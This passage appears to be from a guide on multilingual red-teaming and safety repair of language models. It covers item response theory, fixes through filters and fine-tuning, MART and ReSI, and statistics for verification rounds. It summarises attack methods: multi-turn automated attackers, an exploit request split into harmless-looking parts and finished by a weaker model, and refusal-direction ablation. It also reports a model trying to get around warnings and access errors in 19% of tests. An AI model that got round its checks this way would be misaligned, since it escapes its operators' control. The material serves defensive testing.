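A high violation rate in Swahili could mean that the model is weak everywhere, that the prompts are difficult in any language, that Swahili is a problem for models in general, or that a few prompts cause trouble only in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues used item response theory to separate these explanations. Exam designers use this statistical method to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Here, the students are AI models and a safe answer counts as correct:

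chance of a safe answer = σ(a × [(r + d) − (p + l + g)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 50%. The factor a measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The other terms suggest where to look for a cause:

| Term | Meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| r | The model's overall robustness | Its safety training in general |
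| d | How much this model's robustness changes in this language | Its safety training in the language |
| p | The prompt's difficulty in English | Whether the harm is subtle or the prompt is ambiguous |
| l | The language's difficulty for all the models | Whether models in general lack data in it |
| g | The prompt's specific gap in this language | The translation, then the local meaning |

For example, if a = 1, r = 2 and the other terms are 0, the chance of a safe answer in English is 88%. If Swahili has a language difficulty of 0.5, the chance drops to 82%. If this prompt also has a specific gap of 3, it drops to 18%. Most of the drop then comes from the gap specific to this prompt, so the team should examine the prompt before ordering more Swahili safety training.

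Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to 1.9 million answers, which they collected by sending each of 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages to 61 configurations of 16 commercial models. A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how random its answers are. The formula alone can't distinguish a hard language from a set of prompts that all happen to be harder in it. The researchers therefore assumed that most specific gaps were close to zero, and used 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages to fix the scale.

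The largest gaps came from a request for help hot-wiring a car. The Bengali translation asked how to warm the car up, so the prompt should be fixed first. Such errors explain some extreme cases, but translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation. Native speakers examined 30 prompts that had large gaps despite perfect translations, and found that 12 involved ideas that were foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening in it. For example, a request for someone's US Social Security number may mean little to a Bengali speaker.

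The model also has limits as a guide to priorities:

- English was the reference language. When the researchers used another language instead, the lists of the 100 largest gaps changed considerably, with an average overlap equivalent to about 55 shared entries.
- The 40 fixed prompts may be poor choices. In a simulation where half of all prompts had gaps in the same direction, the selection method did worse than picking prompts at random.
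- Predictions for an unfamiliar family of models were slightly less accurate than a simple table of how often other models had failed on each prompt in each language.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that difficulty rankings of questions on capability tests correlated only moderately between languages, at about 0.48 on a mathematics test and 0.47 on a general knowledge test. If the same is true of harmful prompts, specific gaps may be common, and few prompts will be suitable for anchoring the scale.

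A team testing one model in a few languages has too little data for this method. It can still investigate the same questions by running each failed prompt in English and on a second model, and by running other prompts in the original language.

### When English is the weakest language

In the same data, 22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in the low-resource languages, and English was their worst language of all ten. These 22 consisted of all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of Claude's five. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often showed the expected pattern, with their highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

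Some of the 22 configurations share an underlying model, but counting each model once gives a similar share, six of 16. Poor comprehension doesn't explain Grok's result. A check found that only 2.2% of its answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali reflected a failure to understand the prompt, and removing those answers changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

On a second set of prompts, XSafety, the number of configurations that did worst in English was again 22, this time out of 53. But eight of them were GPT configurations, which had not shown the pattern before, and eight fewer were Grok configurations. Which models look weakest in English therefore depends partly on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues don't know why some configurations do worst in English. One possible reason is that people wrote the first set in English and attacks work best in their original wording. The researchers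 consider this unlikely because the pattern reappeared in XSafety, but that set also relies on translation.

Lack of training data is a good reason to test a language, but the order of repairs should depend on what the tests find in the team's own model. Grok had a higher violation rate in English than in Javanese, and probably has far more users in English. A team that ranked languages only by how little training data they have would still fix Javanese first and English last.

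Pooling languages can also distort comparisons between models. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the configurations by estimated robustness instead of by overall violation rate, 43% moved ten or more places. Within any single language, the two methods produced largely the same rankings. For most teams, reporting results separately for each language will solve much of the problem without a statistical model.

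### What should lead the ranking

There is no formula for choosing which harms belong in the table. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that a product's own safety rules should come before abstract social biases or ethical principles. What counts as harm depends on the product: a tool for novelists might allow violent scenes that a maths tutor for children should refuse. With specific rules, testers know what to try to break and developers know what to fix.

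Wang and colleagues also want testers to concentrate on what real attackers would do, and to ask who the attackers are, what they want, how much computing power they have and how often they can try before the company bans them. An attack that needs unlimited attempts on a monitored service would rank lower. Attacks over several turns would rank higher than single prompts, because defences against single prompts often fail in longer conversations. For voice assistants, Wang and colleagues prioritise mixed languages, background noise and interruptions. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) describes a similar tradition in cybersecurity, where red teams imitate realistic attackers to find the riskiest weaknesses.

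The main objection is that relying on rules and known attackers leads testers to harms the company has already thought of. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found in interviews that testers start ranking harms when they choose their data. Harms that nobody includes at that stage are never scored. One tester chose mostly prompts about illegal activities because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. Another, who was building a test of social stigmas, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

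Local law and culture also affect severity. One researcher who had moved abroad struggled to judge prompts about cannabis because the law was different at home. Another found that a question about phones and eyesight got a harsh, sarcastic warning in English but an answer in Chinese that told the user not to worry. A single severity score set at headquarters would not reflect such differences.

Sorting findings into categories after reviewing them can reveal harms that a fixed list would miss, but it relies more on the researcher's judgement and makes results harder to compare. One practitioner sorted real conversations into six types of risk after reading them, while another began with 22 fixed categories. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue, however, that trying to find as many failures as possible can also overlook culture and context, and they recommend building scenarios with particular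 communities and specialists. Their evidence comes mostly from academics, including 15 PhD students, so it is less informative about how companies set priorities.

The two positions overlap more than the dispute suggests. Wang and colleagues accept that products should behave differently across cultures and legal systems, and both groups criticise tests that ignore context or stop after one message. They disagree more about who should define harm. Wang and colleagues start from the developer's rules, while Alvarado Garcia and colleagues want affected users and specialists to help write the categories.

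A programme can use product rules and realistic attackers to rank failures it already understands, since these give developers a clear target. Local people should help set severity scores and be able to add harms the rules omit. Otherwise, a stereotype about a Vietnamese region could stay at the bottom of the list because nobody at the company had written a rule about it.

### Why some effort should stay unassigned

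Even a ranking that local people helped to write covers only harms that somebody has thought of or found. An untested cell has no score, which is easy to mistake for a low score. If the team spends all its time on the highest-scoring cells, it will collect more evidence about them and have even less reason to look elsewhere.

A table of harmful requests would not have covered GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices, because it could happen when the request was harmless. To find it, testers had to be free to notice problems with how an answer sounded, even when its content was acceptable.

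There is no established figure for how much time to reserve. For example, six testers with 40 hours each could leave 20% of their total time, or 48 hours, unassigned. If they found 0.45 failures an hour, as Meta's testers did in their later rounds, they would find about 22 in that time. If one in ten were of a new kind, they would find about two new kinds of failure, each of which could affect many users.

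Unassigned time works best with testers who know something the team doesn't, such as how teenagers in Nairobi use voice messages. They can choose their own topics and methods, but should record what they try even when they find nothing. As the launch approaches, the team should also protect these hours from requests for help with known failures, because unknown failures have no owner to ask for testers' time.

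## Repairing what was found and how far a repair carries

Suppose the top-ranked cell is fraud in Thai text. Before choosing a repair, the team has to find out whether the failure comes from the model, the filters or both.

### Finding the faulty part

The team sends the same requests to the model alone and to the full product, and logs whether an input filter, the model's own refusal or an output filter stopped each one. In this invented example, it tests 200 fraud requests in each language:

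| Language | Harmful answers, model alone | Harmful answers, full product | Failures the filters stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12 of 200 | 3 of 200 | 75% |
| Thai | 60 of 200 | 54 of 200 | 10% |

Both the model and its filters work worse in Thai. If safety training reduced the model's failures to the English level, the filters would still let about 11 through, because they stop only 10%. If developers instead improved the filters to stop 75%, about 15 failures would remain. Both repairs are needed to bring the Thai product down to the English product's three failures.

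Other combinations of results point to other repairs:

| Model alone | Full product | Where to look | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmful | Whatever the product adds, such as a system prompt, a search tool or speech transcription | Correct that component |
| Harmful | Safe | The model, which depends entirely on the filters | Safety training |
| Answers harmless requests | Refuses them | The filters or the system prompt | Narrow the rule, or add harmless examples to the filter's training |

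A model that fails behind a working filter is still worth repairing, even though users see nothing wrong. The failure will reappear if someone gets around the filter, or if the company offers the model to business customers without it.

### Turning a finding into a repair

A filter is usually the quickest thing to change. Developers add the requests and answers that exposed the failure to its training data, along with similar but harmless messages, and release the new filter without changing the model. The harmless messages are essential because the filter checks everything users write. If one message in 10,000 is harmful and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it blocks about 100 harmless messages for each harmful one it could catch.

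Some findings need a policy decision before they can be repaired. If reviewers can't agree whether an answer breaks the rules, training examples based on their labels will contradict each other. The rule that GPT-4o should keep to its preset voices, for example, gave OpenAI's developers a clear target for both training and filtering.

To repair the model itself, developers can pair each failed request with a good answer and train the model to produce it, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Microsoft's developers added examples of this kind to the Phi-3 training data after each round. Another method, preference training, uses two answers to the same request, one better than the other. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

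loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

Here p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability before this stage of training, and σ is the same function as in the item response formula. The loss falls when the model shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. For a harmful request, the better answer is a refusal or a safe reply. For a harmless request, the better answer is the helpful one and the worse answer is a refusal, so the same method can also repair false refusals.

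### The Aya study in six languages

A red team rarely finds enough failures to train on, so developers have to generate more examples from them. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues did this in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), starting from prompts that native speakers had written for the Aya Red Teaming dataset. They took 100 prompts in each of six languages (English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic), half about global harms and half about local ones. A language model wrote variations, two models answered them, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The resulting 5,457 examples made up 15% of the training data in the main experiments, and ordinary requests made up the rest.

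The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the better answers and then on the pairs. Its harmful answers to translated test prompts fell by 54.7%, and its answers to ordinary requests beat the original model's 71% of the time. Human reviewers also found fewer harmful answers after training, but they flagged about twice as many as GPT-4 did. They flagged 56.7% of the original model's answers and 30.5% of the trained model's, while GPT-4 flagged 30.8% and 14.4%.

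On the native speakers' own prompts, the reduction in harmful answers ranged from 32.1% in French to 79.0% in Arabic, and answers about local harms in French got worse. Training only on examples of local harms worked better than training only on global ones, even against global harms. It reduced harmful answers about global harms by 77.8%, compared with 66.2% for the model trained only on global harms. For local harms, the reductions were 71.1% and 59.3%. The study doesn't explain why, but the result is a good reason for a team to include its native speakers' findings in the training data, even if it worries mostly about global harms.

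The training covered all six test languages. The study therefore shows that one model can become safer in several languages at once, but not that training it in one language makes it safer in another.

### Training in 44 languages and testing in 60

In October 2026, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, reported tests in languages that the training had left out. To produce enough data, they first had to solve a practical problem: a well-aligned model often refuses to translate a harmful prompt. They got around this with templates:

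1. A language model replaces the words that make an English prompt harmful with labelled gaps, such as "illicit substance".
2. It translates the remaining sentence, which is now harmless.
3. It fills the gaps in the new language, once with harmful words and once with harmless ones. Where they fit, it also uses local groups, places or events.
4. A different model checks the template, the translation and the finished prompts.

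The researchers expanded 2,500 English prompts into 44 languages this way and used the resulting versions of 2,000 prompts for training. They expanded another 200 prompts into 60 languages for testing only.

The models' training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned from refusals and helpful answers, mixed with a much larger amount of general instruction data. Preference training then used pairs of each model's own answers. For the Swiss model Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs concerned harmless requests, because by then the model rarely gave a harmful answer to use as the worse one in a pair. The second stage therefore mostly taught it to refuse fewer harmless requests.

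These are the results on the 60-language test for three small open models, before and after both stages:

| Model | Violation rate, 43 trained languages | Violation rate, 16 untrained languages | False refusals, English | False refusals, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 20.8% → 6.2% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 10.3% → 10.1% | 2.7% → 19.8% |
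| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 6.4% → 5.8% | 4.5% → 5.3% |

Violation rates ended up nearly as low in the untrained languages as in the 43 trained ones, which exclude English. This is less surprising for Bosnian or Catalan, which have close relatives in the training data. But Apertus's violation rate also fell in Basque (13.7% to 1.7%) and Georgian (13.7% to 1.3%), which have none, so the model must have learned something that doesn't depend on similar words.

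Some languages improved less than the averages suggest, or got worse. Apertus improved only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, which was not in the training data, even though the related language Swahili was. Olmo got much worse in Amharic, from 5.8% to 23.1%, although Amharic was in the training data. The original Olmo may have written too little usable Amharic to do harm. If so, the training improved its Amharic more than its caution.

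A repair can also harm users of some languages more than others. After the repair, Olmo's false refusals stayed at about 10% in English but rose sevenfold on average in other languages, and in Swahili they rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. A team that measured false refusals only in English would have missed this increase. The harm is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because human reviewers in a small check accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels, and many of the refusals that appeared after the first stage of training were partial or hedged. All three models' scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, also fell by 7 to 16 points.

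The same method produced the training and test prompts, so the models may have learned to handle that method's style. On MultiJail, an older set of 315 prompts that didn't come from templates, Llama's average violation rate outside English fell from 3.3% to 0.9%. This supports the main result, although the rate was already low before training.

The evidence has a larger gap for a team that has found a problem in one language. Neuwinger and colleagues trained on 44 languages together, so their results don't show how far a repair in Thai or English alone would carry to other languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) gives some reason for caution. Training only on high-resource languages left Qwen3-8B with a violation rate of 23.4% on MultiJail, and it did consistently worse than a method that targets the parts of the model that languages share.

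### How refusal and language are linked inside the model

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) offers one explanation for uneven transfer. The researchers computed a separate refusal direction for a model from prompts in each of four languages (English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik), then removed each one in turn. Removing the English direction made the model comply with nearly every harmful request in all four languages. Removing the Belarusian direction had almost the same effect, with compliance of 90% to 97%. But removing the Bashkir direction raised compliance in English to only 6%, and removing the Tajik direction raised it to 33%.

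English and Belarusian therefore seem to share one mechanism for refusal, while requests in Bashkir and Tajik barely activate it. This fits Aziz and colleagues' finding that the signal for harm is present but weak in low-resource languages. A repair in English might carry over to Belarusian by strengthening the shared mechanism, while Bashkir would need its own examples to connect harmful requests with refusal. The evidence for this is indirect, since the experiment removed refusals instead of training new ones.

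Some developers repair a model by editing its internal activity. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) found that such an edit can also change the language the model writes in. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activity into many features, to find features that predict harmful answers and features that identify the language. They measured how closely the directions of the two kinds of features match, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

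For Hindi, this similarity was 0.52 in a Llama model, 0.54 in a Qwen model and 0.04 in a Gemma model. Switching off the five strongest harm features reduced harmful answers in all three. But Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma used Hindi almost as much as before. In another experiment, Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced Qwen's Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones and switched off the Vietnamese features for harmless answers. Harmful answers fell by only four points, and the model largely stopped writing in Vietnamese.

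Three models are too few to establish a general rule, and ordinary safety training may have different effects. But the results are another reason for teams to record the language of each answer, because a judge that checks only for harm would approve a safe answer in Chinese to a user who wrote in Vietnamese.

### Damage that spreads between languages

Safety can also deteriorate in languages that developers never meant to change. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on a small toxic dataset in one language destroyed safety in others. In another experiment, a model became worse at refusing after researchers fine-tuned it to learn a low-resource language, using no harmful data.

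*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the damage fine-tuning does to safety is hard to predict. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of models from three families on harmless data with similar meaning in nine languages. Changes in safety depended on both the training language and the test language. In one example, an attack in English failed on all three models fine-tuned in English but worked on all three fine-tuned in Chinese. These changes were also largely unrelated to changes in general ability, so developers could not have relied on ordinary benchmarks to detect them.

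Repairing a model in Thai means fine-tuning it in Thai, which can also change its safety in other languages. The same applies when a company adapts a finished model for a new market, so a project to improve the model's Yoruba should count as a change to its safety in English.

### Automated rounds: MART

A program can do part of the work of writing attacks and answers, which can take months by hand. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used two copies of a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, one as the attacker and the other as its target. Both started with ordinary instruction training, and people supplied about 1,700 harmful prompts to start the attacker off.

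In each round, the attacker model wrote new prompts based on those that had worked before, and the target model answered them. Two scoring models rated the answers for safety and helpfulness. Before the next round, the attacker trained on the prompts that got unsafe answers, and the target trained on the answers that were both safe and helpful, which usually excluded blunt refusals.

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
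|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's held-out prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The violation rate on the held-out prompts fell every round, but the rate on the attacker's new prompts rose slightly in the second round because the attacker had also improved. A team that measured only the attacker's success would have wrongly concluded that the repair had failed.

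The scoring model that produced these rates had also selected the training data, so the target could have learned to get good scores from that model in particular. Human reviewers found a smaller improvement, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The researchers stopped after four rounds because the attacker no longer produced enough successful prompts to train on. They suggested that finding the remaining failures would require people or other attack methods.

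### ReSI: searching for a repair and testing it before accepting it

MART used the same training procedure in every round. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, let a program choose a new one each time. ReSI, short for recursive safety improvement, works in three stages:

1. **Collecting attacks.** Three automated methods attack the current model using a large pool of harmful requests. The program keeps only the attacks that a judge scores as fully successful, removes duplicates and excludes anything reserved for testing.
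2. **Trying out recipes.** The program combines each source of attacks with each available training method in a short trial, normally with 512 successful attacks. One method pairs harmful requests with harmless lookalikes, another teaches the model to criticise its own answers, and a third rewards safe answers, but for harmless requests only if the model also helps. Up to two recipes go on to the next stage.
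3. **Training in full.** The program trains on all the relevant successful attacks. If the result refuses too much, it adds harmless lookalikes. If the model has become worse at following instructions, it adds ordinary tasks or trains more gently.

The program accepts a new version only if it passes three conditions at once:

- safety gain over the current model > 0
- harmless requests answered ≥ original model's share − ε
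- instruction-following score ≥ original model's score − ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The comparison with the original model prevents gradual decline. If ε were two points and each round compared the new version only with the one before, usefulness could drop six points in three rounds without failing the test. Of the versions that pass, the program keeps the safest and attacks it in the next round. If none passes, it keeps the current model and stops.

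Zheng and colleagues applied this to four models, which went through one to three successful rounds before the program stopped. WildJailbreak uses the same kind of attacks as the training, while X-Teaming, which adapts its attacks over a conversation, was new to the models:

| Model | Violation rate, WildJailbreak | Violation rate, X-Teaming | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.1% → 0.5% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
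| Ministral-3-14B | 85.2% → 2.6% | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.2% → 0.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 2.1% → 0.4% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

The large drops on X-Teaming are good evidence that the repairs work against more than the attacks in the training data. The best result among four leading commercial and open models was 56.7%, for GPT-5.6 Luna. The repaired models still failed against 17% to 43% of X-Teaming conversations, while failing against almost none of the familiar attacks. The number of harmless requests answered differed by at most seven out of 250, which could be due to chance.

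Testing safety and usefulness together also made a difference. On Qwen, a rival method, MAGIC, did equally well against X-Teaming but answered only 92.0% of the harmless requests, compared with 98.8% for ReSI. The same laboratory has since used ReSI to train *Safin-1.5* (2026), which failed against 32.1% of the X-Teaming conversations, but its new architecture may account for some of the gain.

An acceptance test can catch regressions only in what it measures. Ministral passed even though its score on the GPQA science questions fell from 71.2% to 66.2%, because the test didn't include science. We can infer little about a multilingual product from ReSI's results, because its safety benchmarks consist of English text, with no images or speech. If a similar test had checked Olmo's false refusals only in English, the version that refused 45.1% of harmless Swahili requests would have met that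 condition.

A multilingual programme could check each combination of language and input type separately, and accept a repair only if it makes the target combination safer without significant losses in the others. With 40 combinations, some would appear to get worse by chance, so the team would need to retest any that failed with new prompts before rejecting the update.

### Learning the wording instead of the harm

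A model can pass a test by learning to recognise an attack's style rather than the harm in the request. Ge and colleagues saw this when they replaced their attacker with a method that adds computer-generated strings of characters to harmful requests. These attacks worked best in the first round but soon became less effective, probably because the odd strings were easy to recognise. Training against them brought only a mediocre improvement on requests in ordinary language.

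The content of a request can matter as much as its form. When Neuwinger and colleagues filled the same template with several harmful words or phrases, many models refused some versions and answered others. Testing only one version of each template would have missed about half of the templates that could produce a harmful answer. A repair that works for one named drug may therefore fail for another.

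False refusals can come from the same kind of mistake. In the template data, short requests beginning with words such as "write" or "explain" were almost always harmful, so a model could have learned to refuse any short request. The researchers added about 25,000 short harmless requests to prevent this. A version of Apertus fine-tuned only on the safety data refused 38.7% of legitimate cybersecurity requests, compared with 4.6% when the researchers mixed in general instructions.

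The best way to keep a repair from causing needless refusals is to train on harmful and harmless requests that share as much wording as possible. If the Thai training data includes a request for a fake bank message, it should also include a request for a genuine reminder in the same tone, with the same bank's name and a similar link. The model then can't succeed by refusing every request that mentions a bank. But speakers of the language need to check the harmless versions, because one that still describes fraud would teach the model to help with it.

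## Running follow-up rounds to verify the repairs

Suppose developers have retrained the model on Thai fraud requests, and its failures in that cell have dropped. The team now has to find out whether the model has become better at recognising fraud or only at recognising the training examples, and whether the training did damage elsewhere. This takes six tests:

| Test | What a failure means |
|---|---|
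| 1. Rerun the regression set | The repair didn't work, or a later change undid it |
| 2. Send unseen variants of each repaired failure | The model learned the wording of the examples instead of the harm |
| 3. Have people attack afresh | Other routes to the same harm are still open |
| 4. Try the same harm in languages and input types left out of the repair | The repair didn't carry over, or it weakened safety there |
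| 5. Send harmless requests | The model has become more cautious overall |
| 6. Repeat everything on the exact product to be released | A filter, a system prompt or a late change brought the failure back |

The team runs the regression set first because a program can rerun it overnight, and testers would waste their time on a version that still fails it. If any of the tests leads to another repair, the team starts again with the regression set, since retraining can change any part of the model's behaviour.

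For the second test, someone who hasn't seen the training examples should write the variants, changing the bank, the pretext, the tone and the length. Results can differ a lot even between closely related tests, so running only one can miss a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests that the company built after training had finished to check whether the model would try to get around a block while doing office work. Astra never tried to bypass an automated reviewer's denial, but it looked for a way around a warning or an access error 19% of the time.

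Fresh attacks can expose problems that no single prompt would. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make the model reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The testers never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions they split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. In four of those sessions, they got a working attack after a less capable model supplied the missing steps. Anthropic's policy allows the individual requests, so scoring each answer separately would have recorded no failure.

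The fourth test covers the repaired cell's neighbours. For Thai fraud, these include Thai speech, pictures of Thai text, Thai mixed with English, and Lao, which is closely related. The team should also run these prompts on the saved version of the model from before the repair. If Lao failed 35% of the time both before and after, the repair didn't carry over, and Lao needs its own training examples. If the rate rose from 10% to 35%, the Thai training probably made Lao worse, and the developers should change that training.

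An exact final test uses the same model snapshot, system prompt, filters, tools and app that users will get. The product's results can look stable even when the underlying model has become worse. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had a violation rate of 5.33%, compared with 3.06% for its predecessor, Fable 5. With the claude.ai system prompt, the rates were almost identical, at 0.47% and 0.46%. Anthropic used a near-final version of that prompt and left out some production safeguards, so the test closely but not exactly matched the released product.

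### Why known attacks make a repair look better than it is

These are invented results for the Thai repair, with the old and new versions tested side by side:

| Test | Old version | New version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression set, 60 requests | 48 (80%) | 2 (3%) | 96% |
| Unseen variants, 200 requests | 60 (30%) | 14 (7%) | 77% |
| Failures found by people in 40 hours | 20 | 15 | 25% |
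| Fraud requests in Lao, 200 requests | 70 (35%) | 62 (31%) | 11% |
| Harmless Thai bank messages refused, of 200 | 8 (4%) | 30 (15%) | None |

The result for the variants confirms that much of the improvement is real, but the 96% drop on the regression set overstates how much of the problem the repair removed. The small drops for fresh attacks and for Lao could both be due to chance, and the model now refuses nearly four times as many harmless messages.

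Only 48 of the 60 known attacks worked again on the old version, although nothing about it had changed. Models often answer the same request differently each time, so some attacks get into the regression set by luck. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks, of which 100 work 80% of the time and 900 work 10% of the time. They will record about 170 successes, 80 from the strong attacks and 90 from the weak ones. If they rerun those 170 on the same version, only about 73 will work. A team that compared the 73 with the original 170 would report a 57% reduction without any repairs. To avoid this, the team has to rerun the set on the old version as well as the repaired one. Some of the 90% rejection rate for Llama 2's regression set could come from the same effect.

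Using known attacks to build the repair inflates the result further, because the model may have learned those particular attacks. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reports an average 75% drop in harmful answers, but its training and test both drew on the same red team's work. Microsoft doesn't say whether any of the test prompts were used in training. Even if none were, the figure is weak evidence of how the model handles new attacks. To measure that, new testers would have had to spend equal time attacking the first and last versions.

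For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. It also assembled a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half written by an attacker model that had supplied no training data. If a model refuses the familiar half much more often than the unfamiliar half, it has probably learned one attacker's style.

The fixed set is less useful for comparing Astra with older models. OpenAI points out that attackers wrote its prompts to break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. A fairer comparison lets the attacker adapt to each model. OpenAI ran one with attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns, and counted a model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra improved on earlier models in this test as well, although the attackers were quite different from those in its training.

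A repair can look more or less complete depending on the test. Meta reports that the violation rate on StrongREJECT v2 fell by 98% between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of Muse Spark. On FORTRESS, a third-party test that measures something different, the risk score fell by only 39%, from 20.2 to 12.3.

A translated attack isn't a new test, because a model that has trained on an English prompt may have partly learned the Thai version too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such contamination is harder to detect in multilingual tests, many of which are translations of older English ones. It recommends protecting test sets and replacing prompts regularly. Once developers use failures from a new test set to repair the model, the team needs to move that set to the regression tests and write another.

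### How many prompts a clean result needs

If a model gives no harmful answers to n prompts, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3 divided by n:

| Prompts without a violation | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

In one test of Fable 5.1, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan failed to get useful information on any of 100 harmful queries. The attacker's true success rate on similar queries could still be as high as 3%.

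Comparing two versions takes more prompts than checking one. The number needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two violation rates. The factor 7.85 gives the team an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. To tell 2% from 5%, the team needs about 590 prompts per version. To tell 5% from 20%, it needs only about 75. Large repairs are therefore cheap to verify, while showing that a fairly safe model has become very safe is expensive.

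Testing one version with 300 prompts in each of the 480 cells in the earlier example test plan would take 144,000 prompts. A person scoring one answer every two minutes would need 4,800 hours, not counting the harmless requests.

### False alarms among hundreds of cells

Even if nothing has changed between two versions, testing 480 cells at the 5% level will produce about 24 apparent changes (480 × 0.05). If the tests are two-sided, about half of these will look like improvements, which a team may wrongly attribute to its repair.

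A common safeguard is the Holm correction, which sorts the results by how unlikely they would be if nothing had changed. With 480 tests, the least likely result must have a probability below 0.05/480, or about 0.01%, to count as significant. The next must be below 0.05/479, and so on until one fails. Wan and colleagues used this correction when they compared automated evaluators. The HarmBench classifier found a gap between the two Llama models, 4.4% against 1.9%, that looked significant alone because it would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, but it was not significant after the correction.

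With so many cells, however, a strict correction will miss many real problems unless the team uses far more prompts. To tell 2% from 5% at the 0.01% level, it would need about 1,660 prompts per version instead of 590. The team can use fewer prompts if it treats the first results as provisional and retests the flagged cells with new prompts. Suppose 20 of the 480 cells have really become worse, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. The first pass flags about 16 of these cells, along with 23 that haven't changed. After a retest of those 39, about 13 real problems and one false alarm remain. The team will have missed about seven real problems, but its developers will avoid months of unnecessary repairs.

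### Getting more from fewer prompts

The simplest saving is to send the same prompts to both versions and compare the answers in pairs. In this invented example, 300 prompts go to each version:

| | New version fails | New version is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 6 | 9 |
| Old version is safe | 1 | 284 |

The old version failed 15 times and the new one seven times. If these results came from two separate sets of prompts, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. But both versions received the same prompts, so we can compare them prompt by prompt. They differed on ten prompts, and the new one did better on nine. If neither version were safer, each of the ten would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

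The number of prompts saved by pairing depends on how consistently the two versions fail on the same prompts. If a repair fixes 3.5% of prompts and breaks 0.5%, the team can detect the drop in failure rate from 5% to 2% with about 350 paired prompts instead of 590 per version. If failures in the two versions are unrelated, pairing saves almost nothing. Sending one prompt ten times gives a better estimate of how often that prompt fails but no information about other prompts, so it doesn't count as ten prompts.

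Pooling combines several cells into one estimate. A team could give each of the 40 combinations of language and input type 300 prompts, with 25 for each of the 12 harm areas, for a total of 12,000 prompts instead of 144,000. If the Hindi speech prompts produced no violations, the upper bound on the average violation rate for Hindi speech would be about 1%, but the bound for self-harm alone would be 11%. The team should therefore investigate even a single failure. If one harm area has a violation rate of 12%, its 25 prompts have a 96% chance of producing at least one violation.

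A statistical model can get more from the same data by estimating each cell partly from its neighbours, but this can hide an exceptional cell, such as Valencian pictures for GPT-4.1-mini.

The team can also test only some of the cells, always including the repaired ones, their neighbours and those with the most severe harms, and drawing from the rest at random. Suppose it tests 60 of the 400 remaining cells and finds no serious problem. It can then be 95% confident that at most about 18 of the 400 have one, assuming the tests would reveal it. This estimate requires a random draw. If staff choose the cells themselves, they will tend to pick the languages they speak, and the team will learn little about the others.

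### Equal reductions and unequal risks

A repair can reduce failures by the same percentage in two languages and leave one much less safe. Here both rates fall by 75%:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
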